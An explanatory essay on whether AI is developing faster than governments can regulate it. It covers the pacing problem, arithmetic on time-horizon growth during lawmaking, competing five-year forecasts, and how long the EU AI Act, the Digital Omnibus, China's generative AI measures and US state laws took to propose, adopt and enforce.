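# Is AI developing too fast for governments to regulate in time? The argument, and the evidence for a transformation within five years

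## The two claims and what they mean

Artificial intelligence (AI) is software that learns patterns from data and uses them to produce predictions, text, images, computer code or actions. Arguments about regulating it mostly concern general-purpose AI. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) uses that term for models and systems that can do a wide variety of tasks. ChatGPT is a familiar example. The most capable general-purpose models at any given time are called frontier models. Companies in the United States and China build almost all of them, and over a billion people use conversational AI every week, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026), a group of forty experts established by the UN General Assembly in 2025.

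Many researchers, company heads and officials hold that AI is improving faster than governments can make law for it. This is an example of what legal scholars call the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than the law and institutions that govern it. Some of them also hold that AI will transform society within about five years, which means by the end of 2031 if counted from late 2026. We can call this the five-year claim. Neither claim proves the other, though people often treat them as if they did. AI could outpace legislators for decades without transforming society by 2031, and it could transform a country by then even if the government had its rules ready.

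Put together with some care, the claims make an argument about two durations. Let *L* be the regulatory lag, the time from a new capability or harm to a rule that an authority can enforce. Let *T* be the time left before some particular event, say a sharp rise in unemployment. Government is too slow for that event if

*L* > *T*

*L* and *T* must be measured from the same moment, so if a legislature has already spent two years on a bill, only the rest of *L* counts. Nobody knows either number exactly, so a cautious version of the argument would use the probability that *L* exceeds *T*. Even then, *L* and *T* can't be compared until someone names the event that *T* refers to.

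### The five stages of regulatory lag

The lag has five stages:

1. Notice. Officials learn that a capability or a harm exists.
2. Proposal. A government, agency or legislator publishes a draft rule.
3. Adoption. The legislature or agency passes it.
4. Application. The duties begin to bind companies, often well after adoption, because many laws set a later start date.
5. Enforcement. An authority with staff and legal powers checks what companies do and penalises breaches.

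Estimates of how long regulation takes vary a good deal depending on whether the writer counts to a law's adoption or to its enforcement. Counting to adoption gives a shorter lag, but either result may be called "how long it takes to pass a law". For example, the European Union had adopted a rule requiring companies with high-risk AI systems on its market to report serious incidents, but the duty did not yet bind anyone in July 2026, when the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI still described it in the future tense.

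Governments find it unusually hard to notice what frontier models can do. Bengio and colleagues point out that leading companies have internal systems more capable than those they offer the public, so a capability can exist for some time before any official could see it. Government experts mostly receive the test data developers choose to share, and most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to follow rapid change, according to the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI.

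Governments may also see a capability without knowing what it will do. Bengio and colleagues call this the "evidence dilemma": policymakers who act early may lock in rules that don't work or that do harm, but waiting for conclusive evidence may leave people exposed in the meantime. A government can shorten the notice stage by acting on weaker evidence, but this raises the risk of writing a bad rule. This is one reason *L* is partly a choice rather than a fixed property of legislatures.

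### How official bodies state the mismatch

The plainest official statement of the pacing problem for AI comes from Bengio and colleagues, whom experts nominated by more than thirty countries and international organisations advised. They write that the best systems improve significantly from month to month, while major legislation typically takes years to draft, negotiate and implement. Noticing the need for a law and enforcing it take additional time.

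They worry mainly that a law will become outdated while legislators are still making it. Their example is training compute, the total number of calculations (FLOP) used to train a model. Some laws place extra duties on developers whose models exceed a threshold of training compute. Developers have since learned to improve a model's results by using more computing power when it answers a question. A model can therefore become more capable without its training compute rising, so the threshold may miss models that legislators wanted to cover.

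The usual measure of AI progress is the time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete at a stated success rate, usually 50% or 80%. Task length is measured by how long a skilled human would take. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI cites a finding that the horizon's doubling time is four to seven months for certain software tasks. If a law takes three years from draft to application, the horizon would grow about 35-fold in that time at seven months per doubling, and 512-fold at four months. If the best system could do a one-hour job when drafting began, the best system when the law applied could do a job of about one working week at the slower rate, or about thirteen working weeks at the faster rate. These estimates assume that the trend holds for all three years and that success on test tasks carries over to ordinary work, and people dispute both assumptions.

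The warnings issued at the UN in July 2026 are broader. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI wrote that AI development is outpacing earlier expert assessments and regulatory cycles. In a press release from the United Nations (2026), the panel's co-chair Yoshua Bengio said that capabilities outpace governments' ability to adapt, and that there is currently no scientific guarantee that more capable AI will not cause catastrophic harm. At the launch, UN Secretary-General António Guterres told governments, "Do not wait," according to the United Nations' *Press Conference with the Co-Chairs of the Independent Scientific Panel* (2026). Five days later in Geneva, he told delegates that companies were deploying the technology faster than anyone could keep up with, including the people who build it (*Secretary-General, at First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence, Stresses Safety,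 Human Rights*). Only Guterres was speaking for the UN, as the panel's report carries a disclaimer that it does not represent the organisation's views.

International rule-making is even slower. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (2026) contrasts multilateral negotiations that take years with AI products that change monthly or even weekly. *Managing extreme AI risks amid rapid progress* (2023) had already described governance frameworks as lagging behind technical progress.

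The agreement among these statements is weaker evidence for the pacing problem than their number suggests. The statements are not independent, since Bengio chaired the *International AI Safety Report* as well as co-chairing the UN panel. They also refer to different kinds of speed. Bengio and colleagues mean how quickly the best systems become more capable. Guterres relies on adoption, saying that AI reached a billion people in two years while the internet took fifteen. *Advancing a Global Framework* refers to how often developers iterate. The UN panel supports its sentence about regulatory cycles with measurements of AI, not of the cycles themselves.

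Even if AI changes monthly and laws take years, government will not necessarily be too late. The difference in speed does harm only where a rule depends on details that change. For example, a duty to report serious accidents fits next year's model as well as this year's, but a compute threshold may need updating.

Bengio and colleagues do not endorse the five-year claim either. They think AI progress between now and 2030 could plausibly slow or level off, continue at its recent rate, or accelerate dramatically. Their report supports the view that lawmaking is slow relative to AI, but leaves open how much AI will have changed by the time laws are in place.

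### Five years until what?

The five-year claim comes mostly from individuals, and they are not all forecasting the same thing.

David Dalrymple is a programme director at the UK's Advanced Research and Invention Agency, which funds research with public money. In January 2026 he told *The Guardian* that the world may not have time to prepare for the safety risks of advanced AI. Mint's *‘We will be outcompeted’* and NDTV's *AI Advancing Too Fast?* both quote the sentence from that interview in which he predicts that machines will do most economically valuable tasks within five years. He also made a shorter-term prediction about what will happen to research work by late 2026.

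Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, said in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2025) that AI could eliminate half of all entry-level white-collar jobs and push unemployment to 10–20%. A week later, Fortune (2025) reported a milder forecast from Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher.

| Who and when | Event | Window | Strength of the wording | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|---|
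| Dalrymple, January 2026 | Machines do most economically valuable tasks better and more cheaply than people | By January 2031 | "not science fiction to project" | Mint, NDTV |
| Dalrymple, January 2026 | AI can automate a full day of research and development work | By late 2026 | Would be able to (paraphrase) | Mint |
| Amodei, May 2025 | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs disappear; unemployment reaches 10–20% | May 2026 to May 2030 | "could" | Axios |
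| Douglas, June 2025 | Fewer white-collar workers, by an unstated amount | Mid-2027 to mid-2030 | "almost guaranteed" | Fortune |

In the table, Douglas is nearly sure that the number of white-collar workers will drop but doesn't say by how much, while Amodei names a very large effect but says only that it could happen. Douglas expects the drop even if AI progress stalls today, so his forecast is about firms putting existing systems to use. Someone could accept it and still doubt that AI will get much better.

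The forecast periods also end at different times. "Within five years" means by May 2030 if said in May 2025, but by the end of 2031 if said in late 2026. If people repeat the phrase every year and nobody records the date, the deadline keeps moving.

The period Amodei's claim covers has only just begun, and the early signs don't match what he described. Lichtenberg (2026) reported in *Dario Amodei spent last year warning of an AI white-collar bloodbath* that by May 2026 he was changing his account of what AI would do to office jobs. In July, according to Fortune (2026), Anthropic's own head of economics, Peter McCrory, argued that AI had caused no material rise in US unemployment. This doesn't refute a claim that runs to 2030, and a claim about what "could" happen is hard to refute anyway. Formal forecasting surveys avoid some of this difficulty by asking for a probability and defining their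 terms in the question.

Amodei himself makes the link to governance in *The Adolescence of Technology* (2026), where he writes that humanity is about to receive almost unimaginable power and that it is unclear whether its social and political systems are mature enough to use it. That is a doubt about institutions in general, whereas the Axios interview is about unemployment. Taking the date from one and the worry from the other combines claims about different subjects.

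### Five events that go by the name of transformation

At least five different events pass under the word "transformation".

One is AI that can do tasks that take a skilled person a month or a year. This concerns only capability, so researchers can test for it before any firm uses the system. It matters whether the threshold is a month or a year. A year of work is twelve times a month, or between three and four doublings. On the trend of four to seven months per doubling, year-long tasks would come roughly 14 to 25 months after month-long ones.

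Another is AI R&D automation, the use of AI systems to do the research and engineering that produces better AI systems. Its most extreme form is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build more capable AI systems with little or no human involvement, and each improvement speeds up the next. Dalrymple's prediction for late 2026 describes a much earlier stage. Mint reports that he expects automating a day of research work to speed up capabilities further. If he is right, this event would shorten the time before all the others.

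Dalrymple's five-year claim, by contrast, is about AI doing most economically valuable work. This is close to what many people mean by artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches skilled humans across most mental work, though writers define AGI differently and his claim is not limited to mental work. The claim could mean that machines will be able to do most tasks better and more cheaply, which is a technical achievement, or that they will actually be doing them, which is an economic fact. Taken literally, his words have the second meaning.

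Amodei and Douglas forecast visible change in output and employment, which would show up in national statistics. The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI describes the steps from a capable model to such change as a chain: technology, access, adoption, diffusion, economic outcomes. Access means that a firm can get the system. Adoption means that it rebuilds some of its work around the system. This requires skills, usable data and changed procedures, and high costs, uncertain returns or resistance from staff can delay it. Diffusion is the uneven spread of the technology into everyday use across firms, people and the state. Every step takes time, so the change in output and employment should normally come after the capability that causes it.

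The last event is the arrival of AI that could cause a catastrophe, either through a malicious user or because people lose control of it. This can happen without most of the earlier events in that chain. Bengio and colleagues recount that in 2025 several developers released models with extra safeguards because their tests could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. One such user would be enough to cause a catastrophe, and the rest of the economy might look much as it did before. In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions*, Irving (2026) gives one very high estimate of the danger, a chance of about 50% that everyone dies because of smarter-than-human AI. The estimate has no date, so it shows how seriously he takes the danger but doesn't give a value for *T*.

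### Why both halves must concern the same event

The lag *L* and the time left *T* can be compared only if they refer to the same event. Suppose that a law to protect displaced workers needs four years from notice to enforcement, and that in three years AI will be able to do month-long office tasks. The law would come into force a year after AI gained that ability, but it could still precede mass unemployment, because firms would first have to buy the systems, reorganise around them and decide to employ fewer people. If that took them another three years, unemployment would arrive in year six, two years after the law came into force.

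The same mistake can make a government look safer than it is. If AI will take fifteen years to show up in employment figures, legislators may have plenty of time to update employment law. But they can't use that estimate to judge how long they have to regulate a model that could help a novice make a pathogen, because that danger can arise before firms reorganise around AI.

Late regulation also does more harm in some cases than in others. A parliament can extend unemployment benefits after layoffs have begun, and the law will still help people, though they will have suffered in the meantime. But Bengio and colleagues note that developers cannot recall an open-weight model, whose trained parameters anyone can download, after releasing it. A rule that arrives a month after a dangerous model's release can stop the next such release, but it cannot withdraw the model already in circulation.

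## Why law is said to lag behind technology, and the replies

Long before today's AI, people worried that a rule might come too late to change anything. David Collingridge, a scholar of science and technology, gave the best-known account of this problem in *The Social Control of Technology* (1980), and legal writers have since added their own explanations. The difficulties they describe are all real, but a faster legislature would solve only some of them.

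### The dilemma of control

Collingridge starts from the premise that people can avoid a technology's harmful effects only if they know about those effects and can change the technology. Croy (1996) sets out these two conditions in *Collingridge and the Control of Educational Computer Technology*. Early on, people can change the technology easily but don't know what harm it will do. By the time they know, "control has become costly and slow", in the passage that Genus and Stirling quote in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*.

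His example is the car. In 1908 a government could easily have changed how people designed and used cars, but nobody could foresee air pollution, leaded petrol or the drain on non-renewable resources. Those effects are now obvious, but changing course is hard. One reason is that technologies come to depend on one another, so changing one means changing many. Another reason is political, and *Social Control of Technological Risks* points to groups that form around a technology, have an interest in keeping it, and obstruct later attempts to control it.

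Technology Liberation Front's *The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma & Technological Determinism* (2018) treats the Collingridge dilemma as more or less a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap but are worth distinguishing, because a parliament that could pass a law in a day would have no pacing problem, but in 1908 it still wouldn't have known what to put in a law on cars.

Collingridge thought control was still possible if people preferred decisions that are easy to correct, which he called corrigible. People can discover a mistake in such a decision quickly and cheaply, and undo its effects at little cost. Genus and Stirling list related advice, such as keeping several technical options open and building many small units instead of a few very large ones. Croy objects that correctability costs money, and that a government which can't predict harms can't tell how much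 to spend on it either. His better point is that effects can be partly predictable. The electric car was a new technology in 1990, but people could forecast its effects far better than anyone could have forecast those of the car in 1908. AI in 2026 is also somewhere in between, since officials have test results and some experience of harm but little idea of what later systems will do to the economy.

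### Rules that fit a snapshot

"The Pacing Problem" is the subtitle of *The Growing Gap Between Emerging Technologies and Legal-Ethical Oversight*, a collection edited by Marchant, Allenby and Herkert (2011). In its introduction, Andrew Askland uses privacy law to explain how the problem arises. Legislators write a rule for the data practices they can see, but companies keep changing those practices, and before long the rule's wording no longer fits them.

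Askland thinks this damages all three branches of government, because each applies principles to facts. A judge who misunderstands a technology will extend the wrong precedent to it, and a legislator will apply a sound principle to the wrong activity. Writers on the pacing problem often add that lawmaking is slowing down, with legislatures in gridlock and agencies delayed by procedure. As a result, some technologies fall under outdated rules and others under none.

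Peter French, in the foreword to the same collection, warns that the lag will grow exponentially if we allow it to increase, but he does not measure its size or its growth. His evidence is a list of technologies, including the internet, that changed society in ways nobody had predicted. This supports Collingridge's point about prediction better than it supports a claim about the speed of lawmaking.

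### Four kinds of legal trouble

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, is sceptical of the usual image of a race between law and technology. The image treats both as single things that have each reached a measurable stage, and the people who use it rarely explain why it is apt. She looks instead at what goes wrong in particular cases, from railways to in vitro fertilisation (IVF), and finds four kinds of problem:

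1. A technology may need a law of its own, to restrict it or to encourage it.
2. Nobody may be sure how an existing rule applies to it.
3. An existing rule may cover too much or too little once the technology is in use.
4. A rule may rest on a premise that no longer holds.

She illustrates uncertainty most fully. Before IVF, a child's mother was both the woman who gave birth and the genetic parent, except in cases of adoption. After IVF, these could be two different women, so a rule giving custody to "the mother" no longer had a clear meaning. In *Davis v. Davis*, a Tennessee dispute between a divorced couple over their frozen embryos, the trial court treated the embryos as children and gave the wife custody. The appeal court ordered joint control. The state's supreme court decided that the embryos were neither persons nor property, and balanced the two parties' interests.

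Better drafting can't prevent all such trouble. A careful drafter can specify whether a park's ban on "vehicles" includes bicycles, but can't settle cases that involve things nobody has yet imagined. Bennett Moses takes this distinction from the philosophers H. L. A. Hart and Friedrich Waismann, and concludes that even with "technology-neutral" wording, a legal system needs courts, agencies and law reform bodies that keep adjusting the rules.

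Her account implies that AI has no single regulatory lag, *L*, even within one country, because the four problems need different remedies, which take different amounts of time. A special law has to go through a legislature, whereas a court ruling or a short amendment may settle an uncertainty. In 1970, for example, an amendment to the US federal rules added computer data to the list of materials, such as documents and papers, that litigants must disclose to each other.

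### How far AI moves while a law is being made

The pacing problem has a simple arithmetical form. If a law takes *L* months and the time horizon doubles every *d* months, then over that period the horizon grows by a factor of

*G* = 2^(*L*/*d*)

In the 24 months such a law takes, there would be about 3.4 doublings at the slower rate of one every seven months, and six at the faster rate of one every four months.

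| Months the law takes | Growth if *d* = 7 | Growth if *d* = 4 |
|---|---|---|
| 12 | 3.3-fold | 8-fold |
| 24 | 11-fold | 64-fold |
| 36 | 35-fold | 512-fold |
| 48 | 116-fold | 4,096-fold |

Because *L* is in the exponent, halving the time a legislature takes from 24 months to 12 reduces the growth during that time to its square root, from 64-fold to 8-fold. Delay also worsens Collingridge's problem of prediction. The two columns differ by a factor of about 2.4 after 12 months but 35 after 48 months, so the drafters of a slow law know much less about the systems it will govern.

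The formula also works in reverse, to estimate how long a rule will last. If drafters leave enough headroom for a rule to make sense until the horizon has grown by a factor *k*, the headroom lasts *d* × log₂ *k* months. Headroom for tenfold growth lasts about 23 months if *d* is seven and 13 months if *d* is four, so a law that takes two years to come into force would have used it up by then.

All this assumes that *d* stays constant. If progress slows, the numbers in the table are too high, and if AI speeds up its own development, they are too low.

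### Which rules age

Even if the trend holds, 64-fold growth in the horizon doesn't measure how outdated a law is, and the law may not be outdated at all. Bennett Moses points out that a technology creates legal problems directly when it lets people do something new. An electric can opener saves time, but nobody needed to change the law for it. Similarly, a system that can do a 64-hour accounting job may raise no new question of accounting law, even if its predecessor could only do a one-hour job. But if the longer horizon lets a system break into a company's network without human help, old assumptions about who commits a crime may no longer hold.

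How quickly a rule becomes outdated depends mostly on what it refers to. A ban on deceiving customers refers to an outcome, so it applies however capable the system is, as does a duty to report accidents. A rule that refers to a specific technique, or to a number used as a proxy for danger, is likely to become outdated sooner.

Training-compute thresholds illustrate Bennett Moses's third problem well, because the same threshold can cover too many harmless models and too few dangerous ones. Bengio and colleagues worry that thresholds will miss models that gain ability without more training. Dickinson and Frazier (2025) argue in *How Not to Embarrass the Future* that legislators in California and New York meant their thresholds for the very largest models, but that many more models have passed them or soon will.

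General wording doesn't guarantee that a law will keep up with technology either. The US Copyright Act of 1976 protects original works in any medium "now known or later developed", but Dickinson and Frazier note that courts have struggled to apply it to AI. The drafters had allowed for new media but had not expected machines to generate the works.

A duty can also remain sensible while the people enforcing it fall behind. If a law requires developers to take reasonable care, its wording needs no update when models improve, but inspectors have to know what reasonable care means for the latest model. The pacing problem is then in the agency's staff rather than the statute, and amending the law won't solve it.

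### The law already on the books

Dickinson and Frazier's main reply to the pacing problem is that much of the law needed to govern AI already exists. In the common law, which judges build up case by case, liability for defamation has never depended on whether a person wrote the words. A court can therefore hold a company liable if the company keeps publishing statements by its chatbot that it knows to be false. If an autonomous machine injures someone, the court can ask the usual questions about defective design, inadequate warnings and negligent operation. In *Law Proofing the Future* (2026), Dickinson claims more generally that general-purpose doctrines like these are the most powerful tools for governing technological change.

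Regulators have also been using existing powers. In The Dispatch's *Is AI Moving Too Fast or Is Regulation?*, Will Rinehart of the American Enterprise Institute cites a Justice Department case against Meta over biased housing advertisements and a Federal Trade Commission settlement with the pharmacy chain Rite Aid. The Massachusetts attorney general announced that the state's consumer protection law applies to AI.

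If this is right, *L* is much shorter than the time it takes to pass an AI law. For fraud by chatbot, the rule has been proposed and adopted and already applies, so only notice and enforcement remain. Bennett Moses would agree up to a point. She repeats a story the American judge Oliver Wendell Holmes told to mock a Vermont justice of the peace who felt unable to decide a case about a butter churn because he could find no law of churns.

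But she also gives a case in which a general law seemed to apply and then failed. The Americans with Disabilities Act bans discrimination against disabled workers. In 1995 the federal agency that enforces it interpreted it as also protecting healthy people whose genes put them at risk of disease. The Supreme Court later read the Act's definition of disability as covering only present limits, which seems to exclude them. So for some years workers could have wrongly believed they were protected. Claims that existing law covers AI are open to the same doubt until courts rule on them, and a settlement like Rite Aid's doesn't bind other companies.

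Liability also applies only after harm has occurred, which is too late for some harms. A lawsuit needs a victim who can sue, a cause that the victim can prove and a defendant who can pay. Those conditions often hold for a car crash or a libel, but they would not hold for a pandemic started by an untraceable user of an AI model. Dickinson and Frazier partly accept this, agreeing that new systemic risks may need targeted, temporary statutes on top of the common law.

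### Is the delay a choice?

Joshua Fairfield, a law professor, rejects the premise that law must fall behind. He argues in *Runaway Technology* (2021) that law is itself a social technology and is often "far ahead of technology". People invented firms and money, and they can invent new legal forms when they need them.

The general claim that law lags behind technology is hard to test, but a narrower version is plausible. Much of the delay comes from how governments work. The Centre for Future Generations' *The closing window for AI governance* calls for urgent action, but it also cites Mario Draghi's observation that national and regional layers slow down lawmaking in the EU. Politics can also speed up lawmaking. Dickinson and Frazier think electoral incentives reward visible action and so push legislators to act too soon. None of these factors depends on how AI works. If governments facing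 the same AI systems take very different lengths of time to regulate them, the technology alone can't explain the delay.

Even where the delay is a choice, removing it would have drawbacks. Consultation lets people who understand the technology correct a draft, and a second chamber can stop a bad bill. Part of the lag isn't a choice, because no government can know in advance what a new system will do.

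### The value of waiting, and its price

Other critics accept that law lags but think the lag is often good. Rinehart borrows the idea of a real option from finance, where a firm's ability to delay an investment is valuable because the firm may learn more in the meantime. In his view, a regulator similarly chooses between regulating now and deciding later, and deciding later leaves it free to regulate or not.

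A small calculation shows when he is right. Let *p* be the probability that a technology proves harmful enough to justify a rule. Let *C* be the cost of a rule that turns out to be unnecessary, and *H* the harm that the rule would have prevented during the wait. Acting now wastes *C* if the technology is harmless, and waiting costs *H* if it isn't. Waiting is therefore better when

(1 − *p*) × *C* > *p* × *H*

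If the chance of serious harm is 20%, waiting is better unless the harm in the meantime would be more than four times the cost of a needless rule. If the chance is 1%, the harm would have to be more than 99 times that cost. For many ordinary products, this is a reason to wait.

Critics of early regulation think *C* is large because statutes are hard to remove. Companies build their procedures around a rule, and a compliance industry develops that has an interest in keeping it. Dickinson and Frazier's most vivid example is California's flammability standard for furniture, which in effect became a national standard and filled homes with flame-retardant chemicals. People understood the harm to health only later. Dickinson adds that early laws invite regulatory capture, in which companies bend the rules to their own advantage.

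These cases show that early rules can do lasting damage, but not how often they do. Dickinson and Frazier claim that policymakers are far more likely to err by acting rashly than by waiting too long. That claim needs a count of the early rules that worked and of the harms that delay allowed, and they give neither. The literature on the pacing problem is selective in the opposite direction, since it collects cases where law came late.

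Rinehart's argument also depends on three assumptions that don't always hold for AI. The first is that officials will learn something by waiting. If they learn nothing in a year, perhaps because companies keep their results private, they have incurred *H* for no benefit. Requiring companies to report their results can therefore make sense even to someone who wants to postpone every other rule.

He also assumes that the harm during the wait is bearable. But *H* can be so large that even a small *p* justifies acting, and a later rule can't undo irreversible harm, such as that from the release of a dangerous open-weight model.

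Finally, the case for waiting requires that regulating later be no harder than regulating now, and Collingridge argued that it does get harder. A government that waits keeps its legal power to regulate, but that power becomes harder to use once firms, schools and public services depend on the technology. The Centre for Future Generations makes this argument about AI, though its evidence is ten scenarios, not a measurement of how fast dependence grows. It also concedes that the EU's AI Act risks being premature and may lock institutions into the wrong path.

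Both technologies and rules can become entrenched, and the dispute is largely over which is harder to undo. A mistaken statute on job advertisements may well outlast the problem it was meant to address. But if a developer releases a model that might help someone build a weapon, the harm would be harder to reverse than the law. A rule that expires unless legislators renew it lowers *C* and so weakens the case for waiting.

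### When does a lag end?

Judging whether government is too slow requires a standard for what is fast enough, and there is no agreed measure of adequate regulation. The number of laws passed is easy to count but is not a good measure, because a country could pass many laws that have no effect.

Liu (2026), in *The Biggest Risk of Embodied AI is Governance Lag*, makes one of the more careful attempts to define the lag. He writes about embodied AI, meaning AI in robots and other machines that act in the physical world, and divides the lag into three parts:

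- Observational lag is the time until officials can reliably see where the machines are in use and what they do to people's work.
- Institutional lag runs from a verified signal to a substantive response.
- Distributive lag is the further time until help reaches the workers or regions that lose out.

His test for when institutional lag ends is the useful part. It counts a government as having responded only when it changes an enforceable obligation, opens a formal regulatory or competition review, activates a funded programme or delivers material support. A speech or a preliminary consultation doesn't count. The test is still more generous than measuring the lag until enforcement, since a review may end with no rule.

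Liu would also measure coverage, such as the share of deployments that companies must report. Otherwise a government might score well by reacting promptly to the few deployments it knows about. Existing statistics are poor for this purpose. For example, manufacturers worldwide had 177 industrial robots per 10,000 employees in 2024, but that statistic doesn't cover which tasks the robots had taken over or whether they ran on general AI models. Liu has not yet measured anything with the proposed indicators, and they would need adapting for chatbots and other software, which can spread without anyone installing a machine.

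*An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals* (Carvão, Adler and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that scores the text of a policy on how much it emphasises five aims: safety and security, national security, civil and human rights, antitrust, and industrial policy. Legislators can use it to see a bill's main focus or compare it with other bills. Carvão and colleagues say they do not assess whether a policy works, so a bill could score highly on safety even if it came too late to make anyone safer.

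## How long AI laws have taken since 2021

Enough governments have tried to regulate AI since 2021 that we can measure the regulatory lag in months. In the fastest case below, a rule became binding four months after officials published a draft. In the slowest, the last duties will start to apply more than seven years after the proposal. The numbers in brackets are months since the proposal.

| Law | Proposed | Adopted | Duties apply | Penalties possible |
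|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act: banned practices | Apr 2021 | Jun 2024 (38) | Feb 2025 (45) | Aug 2025 (51) |
| EU AI Act: general-purpose models | Apr 2021 | Jun 2024 (38) | Aug 2025 (51) | Aug 2026 (63) |
| EU AI Act: high-risk uses, such as hiring | Apr 2021 | Jun 2024 (38) | Dec 2027 (79) | Dec 2027 (79) |
| EU AI Act: high-risk products, such as medical devices | Apr 2021 | Jun 2024 (38) | Aug 2028 (87) | Aug 2028 (87) |
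| EU Digital Omnibus: new bans | Nov 2025 | Jul 2026 (8) | Dec 2026 (12) | Dec 2026 (12) |
| China: generative AI measures | Apr 2023 | Jul 2023 (3) | Aug 2023 (4) | Aug 2023 (4) |
| Colorado: AI Act | Apr 2024 | May 2024 (1) | Never; replaced May 2026 (25) | Never |
| South Korea: AI Basic Act | May 2024 | Dec 2024 (7) | Jan 2026 (20) | Jan 2027 at the earliest (32) |
| California: SB 53 | Jan 2025 | Sep 2025 (9) | Jan 2026 (12) | Jan 2026 (12) |
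| New York: RAISE Act | Mar 2025 | Dec 2025 (9) | Jan 2027 (22) | Jan 2027 (22) |
| US Congress: FRONTIER Act | Jul 2026 | Not adopted by Dec 2026 (4) | – | – |

The count starts with a formal proposal, so it leaves out the notice stage. The last column gives the earliest date on which an authority can penalise a breach, though the first fine may come much later. For South Korea, the count starts from the opening of the current National Assembly, because bills from the previous one had lapsed.

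The table doesn't rank governments by competence, because the laws differ too much in scope. SB 53 applies to a few large developers in one state, while the EU AI Act covers uses ranging from toys to border control in 27 countries. Outside the EU, though, the longer delay usually came after a law was adopted. The duties in New York's law start more than a year after the governor signed it, and Colorado passed its law in five weeks but never applied it.

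### Where the EU's 63 months went

The European Commission, the EU's executive, proposed the AI Act on 21 April 2021, fourteen months after publishing a white paper on the subject. The draft sorted AI systems by their intended use. It classed software for screening job applicants as high-risk, for instance, but not spam filters. A model that can screen applicants, write essays and produce code had no obvious place in this scheme, and the draft had no chapter on such models. The draft assumed that each system has a particular purpose, a premise that, in Bennett Moses's terms, was ceasing to hold.

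National governments, which negotiate EU laws in the Council, worked on rules for general-purpose AI during 2022, before OpenAI released ChatGPT on 30 November. The position they adopted on 6 December included such rules but left the Commission to decide later how the high-risk requirements would apply to these systems. In June 2023 the European Parliament went further and voted to place duties directly on the developers of the underlying models. France, Germany and Italy objected in November because they preferred codes of conduct to binding rules. In December 2023 negotiators agreed on documentation and copyright duties for all general-purpose models, plus risk assessment and incident reporting for the most capable.

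The 63 months before the Commission could fine a model provider divide roughly like this:

| Period | Months | What filled it |
|---|---|---|
| Proposal to ChatGPT | 19 | Early negotiation, mostly among governments |
| ChatGPT to political deal | 12 | Rewriting, and the dispute over general-purpose models |
| Deal to entry into force | 8 | Legal drafting, final votes and publication |
| Entry into force to duties | 12 | Time for companies to prepare |
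| Duties to fines | 12 | A further exemption from fines |

In the first 31 months, disagreement and procedure are hard to separate because the EU's procedure resolves disagreement through negotiation. The last 24 months were a deliberate choice. Under the Act's original timetable, set out in the European Union's *Article 113 Entry into force and application* (2024), the duties on general-purpose models start in August 2025, but the Commission cannot fine providers for ignoring those duties until a year later. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

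The EU gained the power to fine companies behind models like ChatGPT 44 months after ChatGPT's release. The slow negotiation had one advantage, because legislators could still change the draft when ChatGPT appeared. If they had finished in 2022, they would have had to amend a new law almost at once.

### Why the EU postponed its high-risk rules

Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties were due to apply from August 2026. Days before that date, the EU postponed the duties with an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI. The deadline for high-risk uses, such as hiring and credit scoring, moved by 16 months to December 2027, and the deadline for high-risk products moved by a year to August 2028. The European Union's *Art. 113 AI Act Entry into force and application* lists the new dates.

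The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) explains the postponement in its recitals, or introductory reasons. Technical standards were late, and so were the national authorities meant to supervise companies. The standards matter because the Act states its requirements in general terms. For example, it demands an appropriate level of accuracy, and an engineer needs to know which tests would demonstrate that. A harmonised standard specifies the tests, and a company that follows one can presume that it complies with the law. The Commission asked European standards bodies in 2023 to deliver the standards by April 2025, but they missed the deadline.

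Neither reason for the delay has much to do with how fast AI improves. Standards bodies work by consensus among experts, many of them from industry, and member states had been slow to set up their authorities. The European Union concluded that keeping the original date would have raised companies' costs without justification. The delay was still a choice, since legislators could have let the duties apply and left companies to interpret them, though enforcement would have been uneven.

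The Commission first wanted the new dates to depend on when the standards were ready, but Parliament and Council replaced this with fixed dates in May 2026 (A&O Shearman, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI*, 2026). Legal 500's *The EU AI Act After The Digital Omnibus* (2026) therefore warns companies not to plan on a further extension. That is sensible advice, but August 2026 was also a fixed date, and legislators will face the same decision if the standards are late again in 2027. Raposo's *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem* (2026) objects that the Act demands too much of high-risk systems, and that Brussels has delayed these requirements without fixing them.

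For some products, the postponement will last well beyond 2027. A company that lawfully sells one unit of a high-risk system before the duties apply can keep selling the same model without meeting them, as long as it doesn't significantly change the design. A private firm's hiring tool could therefore stay exempt indefinitely, although AI products seldom stay unchanged for long. Systems meant for public authorities must comply by August 2030 even if their design hasn't changed.

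### An amendment in 250 days

The Omnibus took 250 days from proposal to entry into force, compared with 1,198 for the AI Act. The Commission published the proposal on 19 November 2025 and the law entered into force on 27 July 2026, according to White & Case's *EU AI Omnibus enters into force, amending the AI Act*. Digital Policy Alert's *Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation* dates the negotiators' deal to 7 May, 169 days after the proposal. Parliament voted on 16 June and the Council on 29 June, and the law was published on 24 July.

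Both laws went through the ordinary legislative procedure. Its formal steps can fit into about eight months, so they don't explain most of the 38 months the AI Act took to be adopted. Some of that time went into the greater amount of work, because writing a new law for a whole economy takes longer than amending one. Unlike the AI Act, the Omnibus also had a deadline that pushed negotiators to agree, because the original duties would have taken effect on 2 August if they had missed it.

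The Omnibus imposed new duties as well as postponing others, though postponing duties may be easier to agree on. It banned AI-generated child sexual abuse material and AI systems that make sexual images of real people without their consent. Narrow bans on obvious harms don't need years of writing standards first, and these began to apply on 2 December 2026, a little over a year after the Commission's proposal.

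### China's four months

The Cyberspace Administration of China published draft measures on generative AI on 11 April 2023. It issued the final version with six other agencies in July, and the measures took effect on 15 August, eight and a half months after ChatGPT's release. The EU's duties on general-purpose models began to apply 32 months after that release.

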